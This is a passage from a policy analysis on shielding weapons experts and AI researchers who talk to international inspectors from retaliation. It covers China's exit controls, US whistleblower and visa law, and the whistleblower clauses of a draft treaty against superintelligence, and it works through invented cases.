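The threat of prosecution gives weapons experts a new reason to keep quiet. In July 2026, Syria arrested a former officer who, it said, had been in charge of sarin depots (CNA, *Syria says arrested Assad-era officer specialising in chemical weapons*, 2026). By September it was preparing the first court hearing for suspects linked to the chemical weapons programme. The people who know most about a sarin depot probably include some who could go to prison for running it. In Iraq, American talk of trials drove scientists away from the Survey Group.

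### Making retaliation a breach of the agreement

An agreement could make harming someone for talking to inspectors a violation in itself, as serious as hiding a weapon. Other states could then respond to the harm without first finding a hidden weapon.

Whether this deters a government depends on what it is hiding. Silencing a scientist pays when

d × V > q × S

where d is how much the silencing lowers the chance that inspectors find the secret programme, V is what discovery would cost the government, q is the chance that others establish the retaliation, and S is the penalty for it. If the agreement sets the two penalties equal, retaliation pays whenever d is larger than q. In an invented case, jailing the one engineer who knows about a laboratory cuts the chance of discovery from 60 to 30 per cent, and outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of proving why she is in jail. The government comes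 out ahead by jailing her. If 40 other people could reveal the same laboratory, jailing one of them might lower the chance by only a point or two, and the penalty would deter it. Fear complicates this, because jailing one engineer may also silence the other 40.

So the rule works better the more people share the secret. It is also weaker than the formula suggests when a government expects to be invaded or overthrown if inspectors find the weapon, because a further penalty would add little.

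The penalty must also come soon enough to help a scientist who may already be in prison. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three chemical attacks carried out in March 2017. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights in the organisation. In May 2026, Syria, under a different government, had still not completed the required measures. A quicker response would be to let inspectors make extra short-notice visits as soon as they report a credible case of retaliation. A government would then gain less from silencing people, because inspectors would come looking for whatever it was trying to hide.

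The main objection is that states have a right to prosecute real crimes. Talking to an inspector should not excuse a scientist who tested nerve agent on prisoners. But governments also commonly use criminal charges to disguise retaliation. More than six in ten reprisal cases in the Middle East and North Africa involve counter-terrorism or security measures, according to a UN report quoted by humanrightsdefenders.blog. The Daily Star's account of an earlier UN report mentions people whom governments had accused of cooperating with foreign entities, a description that also fits an interview with an inspector.

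A workable rule would let the state prosecute a scientist who had talked to inspectors, but not for the disclosure itself, and it would bar the state from using in court what the scientist told them. The state would have to name a particular act and show evidence for it. Abdulghany (2026) similarly argues in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that Syrian prosecutors should not bring chemical weapons charges without a specific incident and evidence. An observer from the inspectorate should be able to attend the trial. A government could still forge evidence, but it would have to present it in front of people who know the subject.

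### Checking on people afterwards

Inspectors could check for harm by meeting privately, at set intervals, with everyone they have interviewed and asking whether anything has happened to them or their relatives.

The OPCW has shown that inspectors can interview the same people again. In February 2026 it held three interviews with experts it had first questioned in August 2025. The purpose was to get more information, and the OPCW did not describe the interviews as welfare checks, but a second meeting does show that someone is alive and reachable.

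Checks, like interviews, have to cover everyone. Seeing all 200 employees of a laboratory twice a year takes 400 meetings, while seeing 50 people picked at random each quarter takes 200 a year. If the state has locked up four of the 200, the chance that at least one of them is on a given quarter's list is about 69 per cent, and over two quarters it is about 90 per cent. With fewer meetings, however, a lone victim is easier to overlook. If only one person is missing, the chance over two quarters is 44 per cent.

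One objection to follow-up visits is that people can be forced to say they are fine. A mother whose son is under threat will say so even in a private room. Shahram Amiri was greeted with flowers when he returned to Iran in 2010, and Iran hanged him six years later. A check in his first month home might have found nothing wrong, so a few visits in the first year are not enough.

The checks also depend on access, which tends to disappear when scientists are in most danger. Even though Syria's government was friendly, OPCW staff left the country in March 2026 because of threats in the region, and the organisation postponed all the interviews about alleged attacks that it had scheduled from late February through April. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites since June 2025, and a government planning to punish its scientists could begin by cancelling inspectors' visas. The agreement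 should therefore treat a missed check as a warning in itself and require the state to bring the person to another location, such as a neutral embassy, within a few days.

### Presuming retaliation

Checks can reveal that someone has disappeared or lost a job, but not why. The agreement could presume retaliation unless the state or employer proves otherwise, because they hold the records and the scientist usually cannot get them. Like the employment fund described earlier, the presumption should cover everyone inspectors have interviewed, whatever they said.

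It works much better for disappearances than for dismissals. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 200 employees, 16 lost their jobs for ordinary reasons in a year and four because of retaliation. If the employer had no chance to reply, it would be wrongly blamed in 16 of the 20 cases. If honest records clear it in 14 of those 16, and fake records clear it in two of the other four, four findings of retaliation remain and only two are right. Findings that are wrong half the time are a poor basis for accusing a state of breaking a treaty, so the fund is a better remedy for dismissals.

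Scientists rarely disappear for ordinary reasons. Suppose that in a year one interviewee in 10,000 disappears for an unrelated reason, and the government secretly seizes one in 500. Presuming that a disappearance is retaliation would then be right about 95 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but seizures are probably much more common than unrelated disappearances in any country that inspectors have reason to worry about.

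False claims are the obvious danger. A researcher who expects to be sacked for poor work might tell inspectors something damaging to gain protection. Protecting all interviewees equally, whatever they say, removes this incentive, but people could still blame an ordinary dismissal on the interview. When Amiri vanished in 2009, a presumption of retaliation would have pointed to a government, but he turned out to be in the United States. Any state that takes in a missing scientist should have to tell the inspectorate in confidence, so that its rival is not punished for an abduction that never happened.

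A presumption that the host state is to blame is harder to justify when a scientist is murdered. Foreign attackers have killed many of Iran's nuclear scientists, and presuming that Tehran was responsible would have been unjust. It would also have given an enemy a reason to kill scientists who had met inspectors, since Iran would take the blame. For deaths, the presumption should apply only if the host state refuses to let outside investigators examine the body, the scene and the police file. An innocent state would usually have good reason to let them in, although after the killings in Iran it might fear that the investigators would pass the names of the victim's colleagues to the killers.

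## What AI researchers in the United States and China risk by talking

As of early December 2026, no international agreement sends inspectors into AI laboratories. A researcher who described secret work to a foreign inspector would have no treaty protection and would be subject to ordinary laws on secrets, employment, travel and immigration. The main danger comes from the government in China and mostly from employers in the United States, although foreign researchers and people who handle classified material there have reason to fear the government too.

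### China's rules on leaving the country

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued new rules on leaving and entering the country in July 2026, and they took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). The rules, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), give officials two powers that matter to a scientist who talks. Officials can stop citizens from leaving, for no fixed length of time, if those citizens break export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. They can also stop people who return from unlawful activities abroad that endanger national security from leaving again for six months to three years.

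The power to stop returning citizens from leaving again complicates interviews abroad. A researcher could talk freely in Geneva, go home, and discover at the airport a few months later that she can't leave because officials had decided the interview was unlawful. Officials must normally give written reasons for the ban and explain how to challenge it. But they can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, and a ban for talking to foreigners could easily fall under that exception.

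It is still unclear how Beijing will use the rules. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who advise companies on complying with them, read the technology provision narrowly. They say officials must identify a violation and can't ban people from travelling just because of their job or employer. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore is more worried, saying that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Timewell (2026), a company in Japan, wrote in a column that it had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the power by 6 November.

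Chinese authorities were stopping AI executives from leaving the country before the new rules existed. In March 2026 the national economic planning agency summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, two Singapore-based founders of the AI company Manus, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about Meta's $2 billion purchase of their company, then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Beijing routinely imposes travel bans on people it may investigate, according to Fortune (2026). The planning agency blocked the purchase in April. By August, Beijing was planning to lift the founders' travel ban now that Manus was undoing the sale, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), which also cites the Financial Times.

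That dispute was about investment rules, not inspectors. But although the two founders lived in Singapore, once they answered the summons they seem to have been unable to leave until the government got what it wanted. A government could hold a scientist the same way until inspectors dropped a request.

### Travel approvals reported by the press

Other Chinese controls are known only from journalists' anonymous sources. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), ThePrint's copy of the article, says that the authorities choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. The industry ministry and both companies did not respond to questions. If the report is accurate, the people who need permission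 are largely those inspectors would most want to meet.

Four months later Bloomberg reported that the controls had been extended to families. Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives must now get approval even for a short trip, according to 黃 (2026), *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of the report. The summary adds that the rule is not a blanket ban and that nobody outside the government knows how many families it affects. Another summary, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), says that agencies told several specialists about the family rule, according to two sources. It also says that Beijing plans to add more people over time.

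The family rule would weaken interviews abroad even if the government never threatened anyone. Officials could approve a scientist's trip but reject his daughter's application, and he would travel knowing that she was still within their reach. Iran had much the same hold over Shahram Amiri through his son.

There are also less reliable reports of held passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* cites Bloomberg for the claim that researchers at private AI companies are handing their passports to their employers. But the Bloomberg article that ThePrint carried mentions required approvals for private AI staff, and held passports only for Communist Party officials and senior executives of state-owned companies.

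Song and Guan point out that an employer's custody of travel documents is legally different from an exit ban, which the authorities impose and border officers enforce. The distinction would matter to anyone drafting an agreement, because a host state could keep a promise not to issue exit bans against people whom inspectors want to interview while those people's employers kept their passports.

### How China could treat an answer

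Travel controls do not prevent an interview in Beijing or Hangzhou, but a researcher there would have to worry about how the law treats the conversation itself.

Song and Guan advise technology companies to ask whether "oral communications" could count as sending controlled technology across the border. If they do, an inspector who asks how a laboratory trained a model might be asking for an unlicensed export. Similarly, under American law, telling a foreigner about controlled technology can count as an export even if both people are in California.

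Secrecy law is more frightening. China's Criminal Law punishes people who illegally provide state secrets or intelligence to institutions, organisations or individuals outside the country, with penalties of up to life in prison, or death in the gravest cases. The recipient does not have to be a spy agency, so an international inspectorate could qualify. The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, also covers documents and data that are not state secrets but bear on national security and interests.

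Suppose an engineer in China tells an inspector that her company trained a model on 5,000 chips it had not declared. Prosecutors could charge her under any of several laws even though she shared no code or training method, because the number is unpublished, it concerns a technology that Beijing treats as strategic, and she gave it to a foreigner.

If China had joined an agreement that permitted such interviews, she could argue that her answer was legal. That defence would be strong if the agreement let her speak about any possible violation, but much weaker if China had authorised her to discuss only declared work, because she would then have had no permission to mention the undeclared chips.

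### American contracts and shares

Researchers at American laboratories can normally fly to an interview abroad without asking the government, but contracts stop many of them from talking. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained in a 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn*, that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

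*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes AI staff who answered an anonymous survey. One believed that going to the government would have breached agreements they had signed. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". We can't tell from a few quotations how common these fears are, and Wilson and colleagues had a reason to choose worrying ones because they were arguing for a new law. Still, the quotations show that some employees do not know whom they may talk to, even among American officials.

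Much of the pay in these jobs is equity (shares or something similar), which usually vests, or becomes the employee's own, in stages over several years. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If half is equity and an engineer has three years of vesting left, dismissal would cost her about $835,000 on top of her salary. If talking raises her chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points, as in the invented laboratory described earlier, her expected loss from the equity alone is about $50,000.

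Ganz and Koch think an employee who proved retaliation could probably recover the shares, but they want this written explicitly into law. An unclear law wouldn't be much use here, because few people will risk that much money on how a judge reads old cases.

OpenAI employees also once felt pressured to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company, to keep shares that had already vested. Wilson and colleagues report that OpenAI dropped these terms after employees went public. In July 2024, OpenAI employees also filed a complaint alleging that the company required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The complaint was unresolved in June 2025.

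### Visas, trade secrets and clearances

Foreign researchers make up a large share of the American AI workforce, and many depend on an employer to sponsor their visa. H-1B workers who are dismissed, for example, have usually had up to 60 days before they and their families must leave.

Courts and agencies take far longer than 60 days. When the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett complained of retaliation, the federal investigation took nearly four years. Wilson and colleagues recommend letting AI whistleblowers go to a federal court if the Department of Labor has not decided their case within 180 days. That would be a big improvement for an American, but it would still come four months too late for someone with a 60-day grace period. Ganz and Koch propose a better remedy, letting a dismissed whistleblower stay in the country temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the behaviour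 they reported took place.

An employer can also sue a researcher for revealing trade secrets, which can include training techniques and even suppliers' names. Wilson and colleagues argue that a finding that something is dangerous may not be a trade secret even when the method behind it is one. By the same reasoning, a researcher could perhaps tell an inspector that a banned experiment took place without explaining how it worked. The narrow, agreed questions that Baker and colleagues propose for inspections would help, because a yes-or-no answer reveals very little.

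A researcher could face prosecution as well as action by an employer. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass on stolen trade secrets knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. An independent inspectorate is not a foreign government, but governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff. If a new inspectorate were staffed the same way, an American prosecutor might investigate a researcher who had explained a valuable algorithm to an inspector lent by China.

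Researchers with security clearances have the least freedom to talk. Giving classified information to a foreign official without authorisation is a crime, whatever the motive. American law gives cleared staff protected ways to report wrongdoing, but to inspectors general (internal watchdogs in government agencies) and Congress, not to weapons inspectors. As AI work moves into classified programmes, more of the people who know about a violation will have only those ways to report it.

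### Would American whistleblower law cover an inspector?

| Law | What it protects | Does it cover a foreign or international inspector? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts | Reports of securities fraud and some other financial wrongdoing, mainly to US authorities | No |
| "Public policy" exceptions in 44 states | Employees dismissed for disclosures in the public interest | Doubtful |
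| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Confidential disclosure of trade secrets to lawyers or US officials, and sealed court filings | No |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of catastrophic AI risks and breaches of the act, inside the company or to US authorities | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill, as it stood in 2025) | Reports of AI dangers and violations, inside the company or to the US government | No |

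The state exceptions offer doubtful protection because courts have usually required employees to point to a specific statute that their employer broke. An international agreement would provide such a statute only if Congress turned it into American law.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the law written most directly for AI laboratories. Its whistleblower provisions cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. These staff can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The danger must also be catastrophic, which Ganz and Koch describe as a foreseeable and material risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, through one of several listed pathways.

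Many violations of a research ban would fall short of that. Six people who test a forbidden algorithm on a few chips may have broken an international agreement without endangering anybody yet. SB 53 would not protect a colleague who reported them only for breaking the agreement, because the only rule violations it covers are violations of SB 53 itself.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection to AI staff across the country. Wilson and colleagues urged Congress to pass it in June 2025. Even under Ganz and Koch's model law, published in July 2026 and more ambitious than SB 53, outside reports would go only to US authorities. Ganz and Koch also advise against protecting public disclosure, because American law has no precedent for it. Neither paper is about arms control, so they can hardly be faulted for leaving out foreign inspectors. But if every reform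 they propose passed, a researcher who talked to an inspector from an international agency would still be unprotected.

Two of their other ideas would suit inspections well. The first would protect anyone whose employer believes they are a whistleblower, even if the employer is wrong. If only four people knew about a hidden cluster of chips and one of them told inspectors, the other three would be protected too. The second would protect relatives and co-workers if harming them would deter someone from speaking.

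Researchers can already make some reports indirectly, by telling an American authority, which can then tell the inspectorate. This keeps the researcher within existing law as long as the report qualifies. But it relies on the government to pass on evidence against a company in its own country, perhaps one it has been funding, and it is useless if the government is running the banned project.

### Comparing the two countries

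Much of what outsiders know about China's controls comes from a few anonymous sources who spoke to one news agency. The evidence on the United States is public, but much of it comes from campaigners for stronger laws, who naturally focus on the gaps in existing law.

| Harm | Kind | Does it reach relatives? | Who could remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel approval or exit ban (China) | Legal | Yes, reportedly for some families | The government |
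| Prosecution for giving secrets to foreigners (both) | Legal, and physical if it leads to prison | Indirectly | The government |
| Loss of an employer-sponsored visa (mainly US) | Legal | Yes, where their visas depend on it | The government |
| Dismissal and lost shares (both) | Financial | Through the household's income | The employer, or legislators |
| Trade-secret lawsuit (both) | Legal and financial | Through the household's income | The employer, or legislators |

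Both governments can imprison a researcher for giving secrets to foreigners. An American defendant would have better chances of an open trial, an independent lawyer and sympathetic press coverage, which matter a great deal when the charge is really retaliation. But a foreign researcher in San Francisco could lose her home within two months because of her manager's decision, without a prosecutor having to prove anything.

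Beijing could probably clear the way for candid interviews faster than Washington could. Most of the Chinese obstacles in the table are government decisions, so the government could approve every trip and authorise every answer in a week, but it could reverse those decisions just as quickly. Overriding American companies' contracts would probably require an act of Congress, which might take years, but a later administration could not quietly undo the act. A researcher who expects to live with the consequences for decades should prefer protection set in law, even if it takes longer.

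Some researchers face risks in both countries. A Chinese citizen at an American laboratory may depend on her employer for her visa and have parents in Hangzhou. If she tells inspectors about her employer, she risks losing her right to live in America. If her answer also involves information Beijing considers its own, China may stop her from leaving after her next visit home. Neither country could fully protect her on its own.

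### Could foreign attackers target AI researchers?

An AI specialist died in Israel's June 2025 attacks on Iran, but he may not have been the intended victim, so his death is poor evidence that AI expertise makes anyone a target.

Reports about China mention the danger of being detained abroad. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities warned leading AI entrepreneurs against travelling to the United States, partly because Americans might detain executives as diplomatic leverage. The authorities also wanted to prevent leaks, so the warning is weak evidence of an American plan. Americans have a similar worry about China. AFP reports that China took Min Zin, a political analyst and US citizen, into custody in June 2026. The US government says China held him improperly, while the Chinese government says it suspected him of breaking the law. He was not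 an AI researcher, but an expert who had just discussed secret work with inspectors would be easier to accuse.

The history of assassinations is somewhat reassuring for AI researchers in the United States and China. Egypt, Iran and Iraq, the most frequent targets that Jordan and Whitlark identify, had no nuclear weapons, whereas a state that killed researchers in California or Beijing would be provoking a nuclear power. AI researchers in smaller countries have less reason to feel reassured, and everyone would have less reason if a government came to believe that a rival's next model threatened its survival.

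Inspectors should still guard their interview schedules, as they would need to in Iran, because an attacker could learn from them which few people matter most. China's reported list of strategically important researchers carries the same danger.

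## Protections in draft AI agreements, tested on three researchers

No law in force protects a researcher who tells an international inspector about secret AI work, but several proposed treaties would. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) called for whistleblower protections. The most detailed clauses come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every intellectual task).

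*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of AI training runs, track AI chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. The draft has fifteen articles, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

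### What the draft promises

Article X protects people who, in good faith, give the coalition or any member state credible information about an actual or planned violation. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, as well as relatives and close associates who help the whistleblower or are in danger because of the disclosure.

Member states must prevent retaliation against all these people. The forbidden acts include dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation, criminal charges, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot block a protected report. Mistreating a whistleblower, or revealing a protected identity without authorisation, breaches the agreement. Member states must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them safe-conduct documents and coordinate their secure transit.

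Iraqi scientists had no such protections in 2002. Scher and colleagues wrote the clauses partly because the IAEA's safeguards do not protect an informant from their own government. They acknowledge that, to fulfil the asylum promise, states might have to amend or supplement the 1951 Refugee Convention, which protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", so that AI whistleblowers clearly qualify. The draft also does not specify which relatives count as family, how long protection lasts or who pays for it.

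In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend holding interviews in neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety, and creating reporting channels that work under intense state surveillance. They rate the feasibility of both interviews and whistleblower programmes as high and think each could be ready in less than a year. That may be true of the offices and procedures, but UNMOVIC had full legal authority to hold private interviews and still completed few of them. Scher's 2026 paper on research bans adds that asylum guarantees covering a whistleblower's family might encourage people to report.

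### Changes that favour governments

An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its authors call it illustrative and say they are not well versed in international law. The whistleblower clauses are almost the same in both versions, but the rules around them differ (cf. the book's *Article IX* and *Article X*).

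| Subject | Book version | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who interviews researchers | The treaty's own agency | The United States and China; the researcher's home state may oversee |
| What the coalition monitors about researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |
| Who approves a challenge inspection | A majority of the Executive Council | All members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China |
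| What the two leading powers receive | No special rule in Article X | Everything the coalition's technical body learns |

Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing to insist on checking each other directly, and most of the changes fit that expectation. But the changes make things harder for researchers, because a scientist in Beijing would be answering American officials instead of an international agency, possibly with a Chinese official watching.

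The new rule on sharing information may also defeat the promise to protect identities. One paragraph of Article X allows the technical body to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. Another requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a Chinese engineer reports a violation by China, the sharing rule seems to require the body to pass her report to Beijing.

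The draft permits anonymous reports, which would keep her name out of the files, but she would have to give it to claim asylum. A better solution would be a separate office that keeps names and original statements and gives both governments only its conclusions. Governments would have some reason to dislike this, because the Curveball case shows the danger of relying on a source they cannot question. Examiners from neutral countries could question the source on their behalf and report how credible they found the account.

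### A researcher who reports nothing

Suppose inspectors summon an engineer who truthfully tells them she has seen no violation. A week later they use satellite images to find a hidden laboratory, and her government wrongly blames her and imprisons her. On a natural reading, Article X would not protect her, because she gave nobody information about a violation. She does not qualify as a whistleblower's associate either, since there was no whistleblower.

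Like the employment fund, the clause should cover everyone inspectors have interviewed or asked to interview, so that claiming protection doesn't reveal whether someone talked. It should also cover anyone a government or employer believes has talked. The asylum offer should cover the same people if they are in danger.

### Immunity for people who confess

Many of the people who know most about a banned project will have worked on it. The draft requires each member state to penalise restricted research severely enough to deter it, and Scher thinks the penalties could plausibly include prison. He also suggests that several employees of each high-risk organisation could regularly sign statements that no restricted research is under way. Anyone pressured into signing a false statement would then have a second offence to confess.

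The draft does not explicitly grant such people immunity. It forbids retaliatory criminal charges, but a government could claim that it was prosecuting the research, as the agreement requires, and not the report. A government that had ordered the research could even use the law meant to prevent it to jail the person who revealed it. The draft also requires a system for reporting accidental restricted discoveries, but does not promise that researchers who report them will go unpunished.

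A footnote in Scher and colleagues suggests that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The Refugee Convention excludes people when there are serious reasons to think they have committed such a crime. If states adopted the idea, a researcher who fled a secret project might lose the right to asylum by describing their part in it.

Immunity can be narrow or broad. Narrow immunity stops prosecutors from using what the researcher told inspectors, or evidence found through it. This would do little to protect a researcher in a secret state project, because the government that ran the project already has all the evidence. That researcher would need broad immunity, which rules out any prosecution for the research itself.

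Broad immunity for the first member of a team to confess would also make it harder for the team to stay silent. In a hypothetical secret project with ten members, each has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. For any one member, the chance that at least one of the other nine reports it is 1 − 0.97⁹, or about 24 per cent, in the first year and 56 per cent over three years. A member who stays silent risks prison if a colleague confesses first, but can avoid prosecution by confessing before anyone else does. Competition authorities use the same method to break up price-fixing cartels.

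Researchers could abuse immunity by breaking the rules, profiting from the violation, and confessing when they are about to be caught. The agreement could limit immunity to people who come forward before inspectors know of the project, and deny it to those who ordered the work or still lie about it. Immunity should cover the research and any false statements made to hide it, but not other crimes. Every member state would have to honour it, because otherwise a researcher with immunity at home could be arrested in another country.

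### A register of researchers

The draft would let the coalition monitor the jobs of people who used to work on now-restricted topics or who work in neighbouring fields. An expert who suddenly has no visible employer may have joined a secret project. The danger is that a foreign attacker could draw the same conclusion.

Scher and colleagues counted a total of 2,708 contributors credited on six AI models. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. Since many of the names are already public, an intelligence service would learn little from a list of them, but much more from regular updates about who had changed jobs or disappeared from view.

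They could also mislead it. Suppose 10 of 5,000 researchers join a secret project in one year, and 250 others drop out of sight because they are ill, raising children or starting a company. Inspectors could ask all 260 what they were doing. An attacker who assumed that all 260 had joined the project would be wrong about 250 of them, or 96 per cent.

Without the register, inspectors would not know who the researchers are and could not notice when one goes missing, but they could store less in it. A name and the date inspectors last confirmed the person's job would be enough for most checks. Home addresses, travel plans and interview notes should be kept elsewhere, if at all. Dropping "whereabouts" from the later version was sensible, but the rule that gives Washington and Beijing everything the technical body knows would still give two intelligence services access to the register.

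### Twenty inspections a year

The draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each member's territory, which would make it harder for an inspectorate to hide visits prompted by tips among unprompted ones. The coalition may also make these inspections only "upon credible information", which would make it harder still, because the host state would know each time that the coalition had information about the site. That information might have come from a satellite, but the state would also look for an informant.

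The agreement could instead set aside 15 of the 20 inspections for sites drawn by lottery. If the other five followed tips, the host state would know only that there was a one-in-four chance that a tip had prompted any given visit. This would work for known laboratories and data centres, but a lottery could not plausibly lead inspectors to a rented office that they had no reason to know about.

The Executive Council decides by consensus, so as long as the United States and China are its only members, each can block an inspection of its own territory. The Council also considers the evidence before it decides, which would warn the accused government and perhaps give it a clue about the source. One remedy would be for the inspectorate to submit ten sites at a time, nine chosen at random, for the Council to accept or reject as a batch.

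Consensus also weakens the ban on retaliation. The Council must decide that a violation took place before it can demand more monitoring or call for sanctions. If China jailed a whistleblower, it could veto that finding, and the United States could do the same if it jailed one. The other side could still protest or leave the agreement, but those are drastic responses to the jailing of one engineer.

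### Lin, at a laboratory in Beijing

Lin is an invented researcher at a private laboratory in Beijing. She is a Chinese citizen, and her parents live in Hangzhou. She and 29 colleagues know that the laboratory has tested a banned training method.

Secrecy is Lin's best protection, and the visiting scheme would hide that she had reported anything. If the inspectors' follow-up left the government thinking there was a 20 per cent chance that someone had talked, that would be about 0.7 per cent for each of 30 people. Lin might accept this, since it is below the 1.5 per cent limit of the scientist in the earlier example who feared for several lives. But the draft might require the technical body to hand over the coalition's files, and a further 1 per cent chance that officials would find her name in them would push her above that limit.

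She might not be able to relocate. The draft forbids a government from restricting her movement in retaliation, but under China's reported travel controls, officials could refuse her permission to leave and say the refusal had nothing to do with the inspectors. If she asked for safe conduct as a whistleblower, she would identify herself to the government she feared.

Before the first interview, China would therefore have to grant travel permission to everyone on the inspectors' list and to the relatives each of them names. Lin's parents might still refuse to leave. If they did, she should probably stay too, since her sudden departure would draw attention to them.

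An employment fund on the terms described earlier could pay Lin if the laboratory dismissed her, but she worries more about prison. The draft cancels private confidentiality agreements but does not expressly suspend state secrets laws, so China would need to authorise answers to inspectors under its own law before anyone gave them.

If officials punished her anyway, the Executive Council could not act without China's agreement. Follow-up checks might reveal that she was missing, but probably not that someone had threatened her parents. The package does not protect her against that kind of threat, which may be enough to stop her from speaking.

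### Priya, on a work visa in San Francisco

Priya is an Indian citizen with an H-1B visa, a job at an American AI company and three years of unvested shares. She has noticed that one of the company's training runs used a method that is not on the coalition's list of approved techniques. The government is unlikely to imprison her for saying so, but her manager could end her career in America.

The draft deals with many of her problems. The company could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against her report, and the ban on retaliation covers dismissal, blacklisting and loss of benefits. It also covers visa cancellation, but nobody would need to cancel her visa, because dismissal alone would start her 60-day grace period.

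Asylum would not solve this, because she has no reason to fear persecution in India and wants to stay where she is. The United States could instead let every foreign employee whom inspectors interview stay and work for any employer for two years after losing a job.

Protecting her shares is harder. Suppose the company dismisses 20 interviewees, four of them in retaliation, and each has $835,000 in unvested shares. Letting everyone keep them would cost $16.7 million, of which only $3.3 million would go to victims of retaliation. A very large company could afford that, but a start-up might not. People who planned to resign would also have a reason to get themselves dismissed instead. A cap on the payout would reduce both problems, but the best-paid researchers would still stand to lose any value above the cap.

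Priya still needs secrecy, mainly from her employer. Under the draft's sharing rule, the American government would receive her report, and it might have contracts with the company. The law should therefore forbid officials from passing on anything that could identify her.

Enforcement is much easier in Priya's case than in Lin's. Once Congress had written the protections into American law, a court could order her company to pay her without waiting for China and the United States to agree. Priya would need a lawyer early, because the company would have several of its own. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes legal support and job protection among the measures governments could use to encourage whistleblowers.

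The package could protect most of her income and her right to stay, but it could not make anyone hire her. The leading companies employ only a few thousand technical staff, so a hiring manager can easily ask a friend about her, and she might never work on a leading AI model again.

### Alex, in a secret state project

Alex is on a team of ten secretly doing banned research for either the American or the Chinese government. The team works in an ordinary office with 16 H100 chips. The draft allows anyone to own that many without monitoring, and, judging by Barnett's analysis, they are enough for much algorithmic research. Inspectors would probably see little from outside, so they would depend heavily on someone like Alex.

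The visiting scheme works badly for him because his government chooses whom to send. It could leave him off the list or give him a cover job and trust him to lie. Wasil and colleagues describe keeping an organisation small as a way to avoid whistleblowers, and a government could closely watch an organisation of ten people.

A secret project needs help from outsiders. Baker and colleagues list finance, procurement and legal staff, security guards, suppliers and senior officials among the people who might know about an undeclared computing site. If 15 such people knew that something odd was happening in Alex's office, and he reported only the address and the presence of the chips, his government would have 25 suspects, compared with ten if he described the algorithm. Inspectors should therefore not press a source like Alex for every detail at the first meeting, even though the details would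 make his story easier to believe.

Alex would be safer if he left the country with his family before inspectors acted. But his absence would alert the team within a day or so, and the Executive Council, which includes his own government, would still have to approve an inspection. After approval, the host state would have another 24 hours to grant access. The coalition could watch the site during that time, but the team could have driven away with two servers in a van long before then, and inspectors might have no evidence except Alex's word.

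He could take documents with him as evidence. That would make it easier to convict him of spying if he were caught, and could spread the method the agreement is meant to suppress. Dated messages, wage records or photographs of the office would be safer than the code, though they would prove less.

Alex most needs immunity and guaranteed work of the three, because he has broken the agreement himself and may be unable to describe his last job to a new employer. Scher suggests that leaders publicly declare secret AI research a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. He cites a 1973 directive in which the head of the CIA told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such a declaration would give Alex a legal argument and might persuade him that he was not betraying his country by reporting it. It would not protect him from a government that had made the declaration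 only for show.

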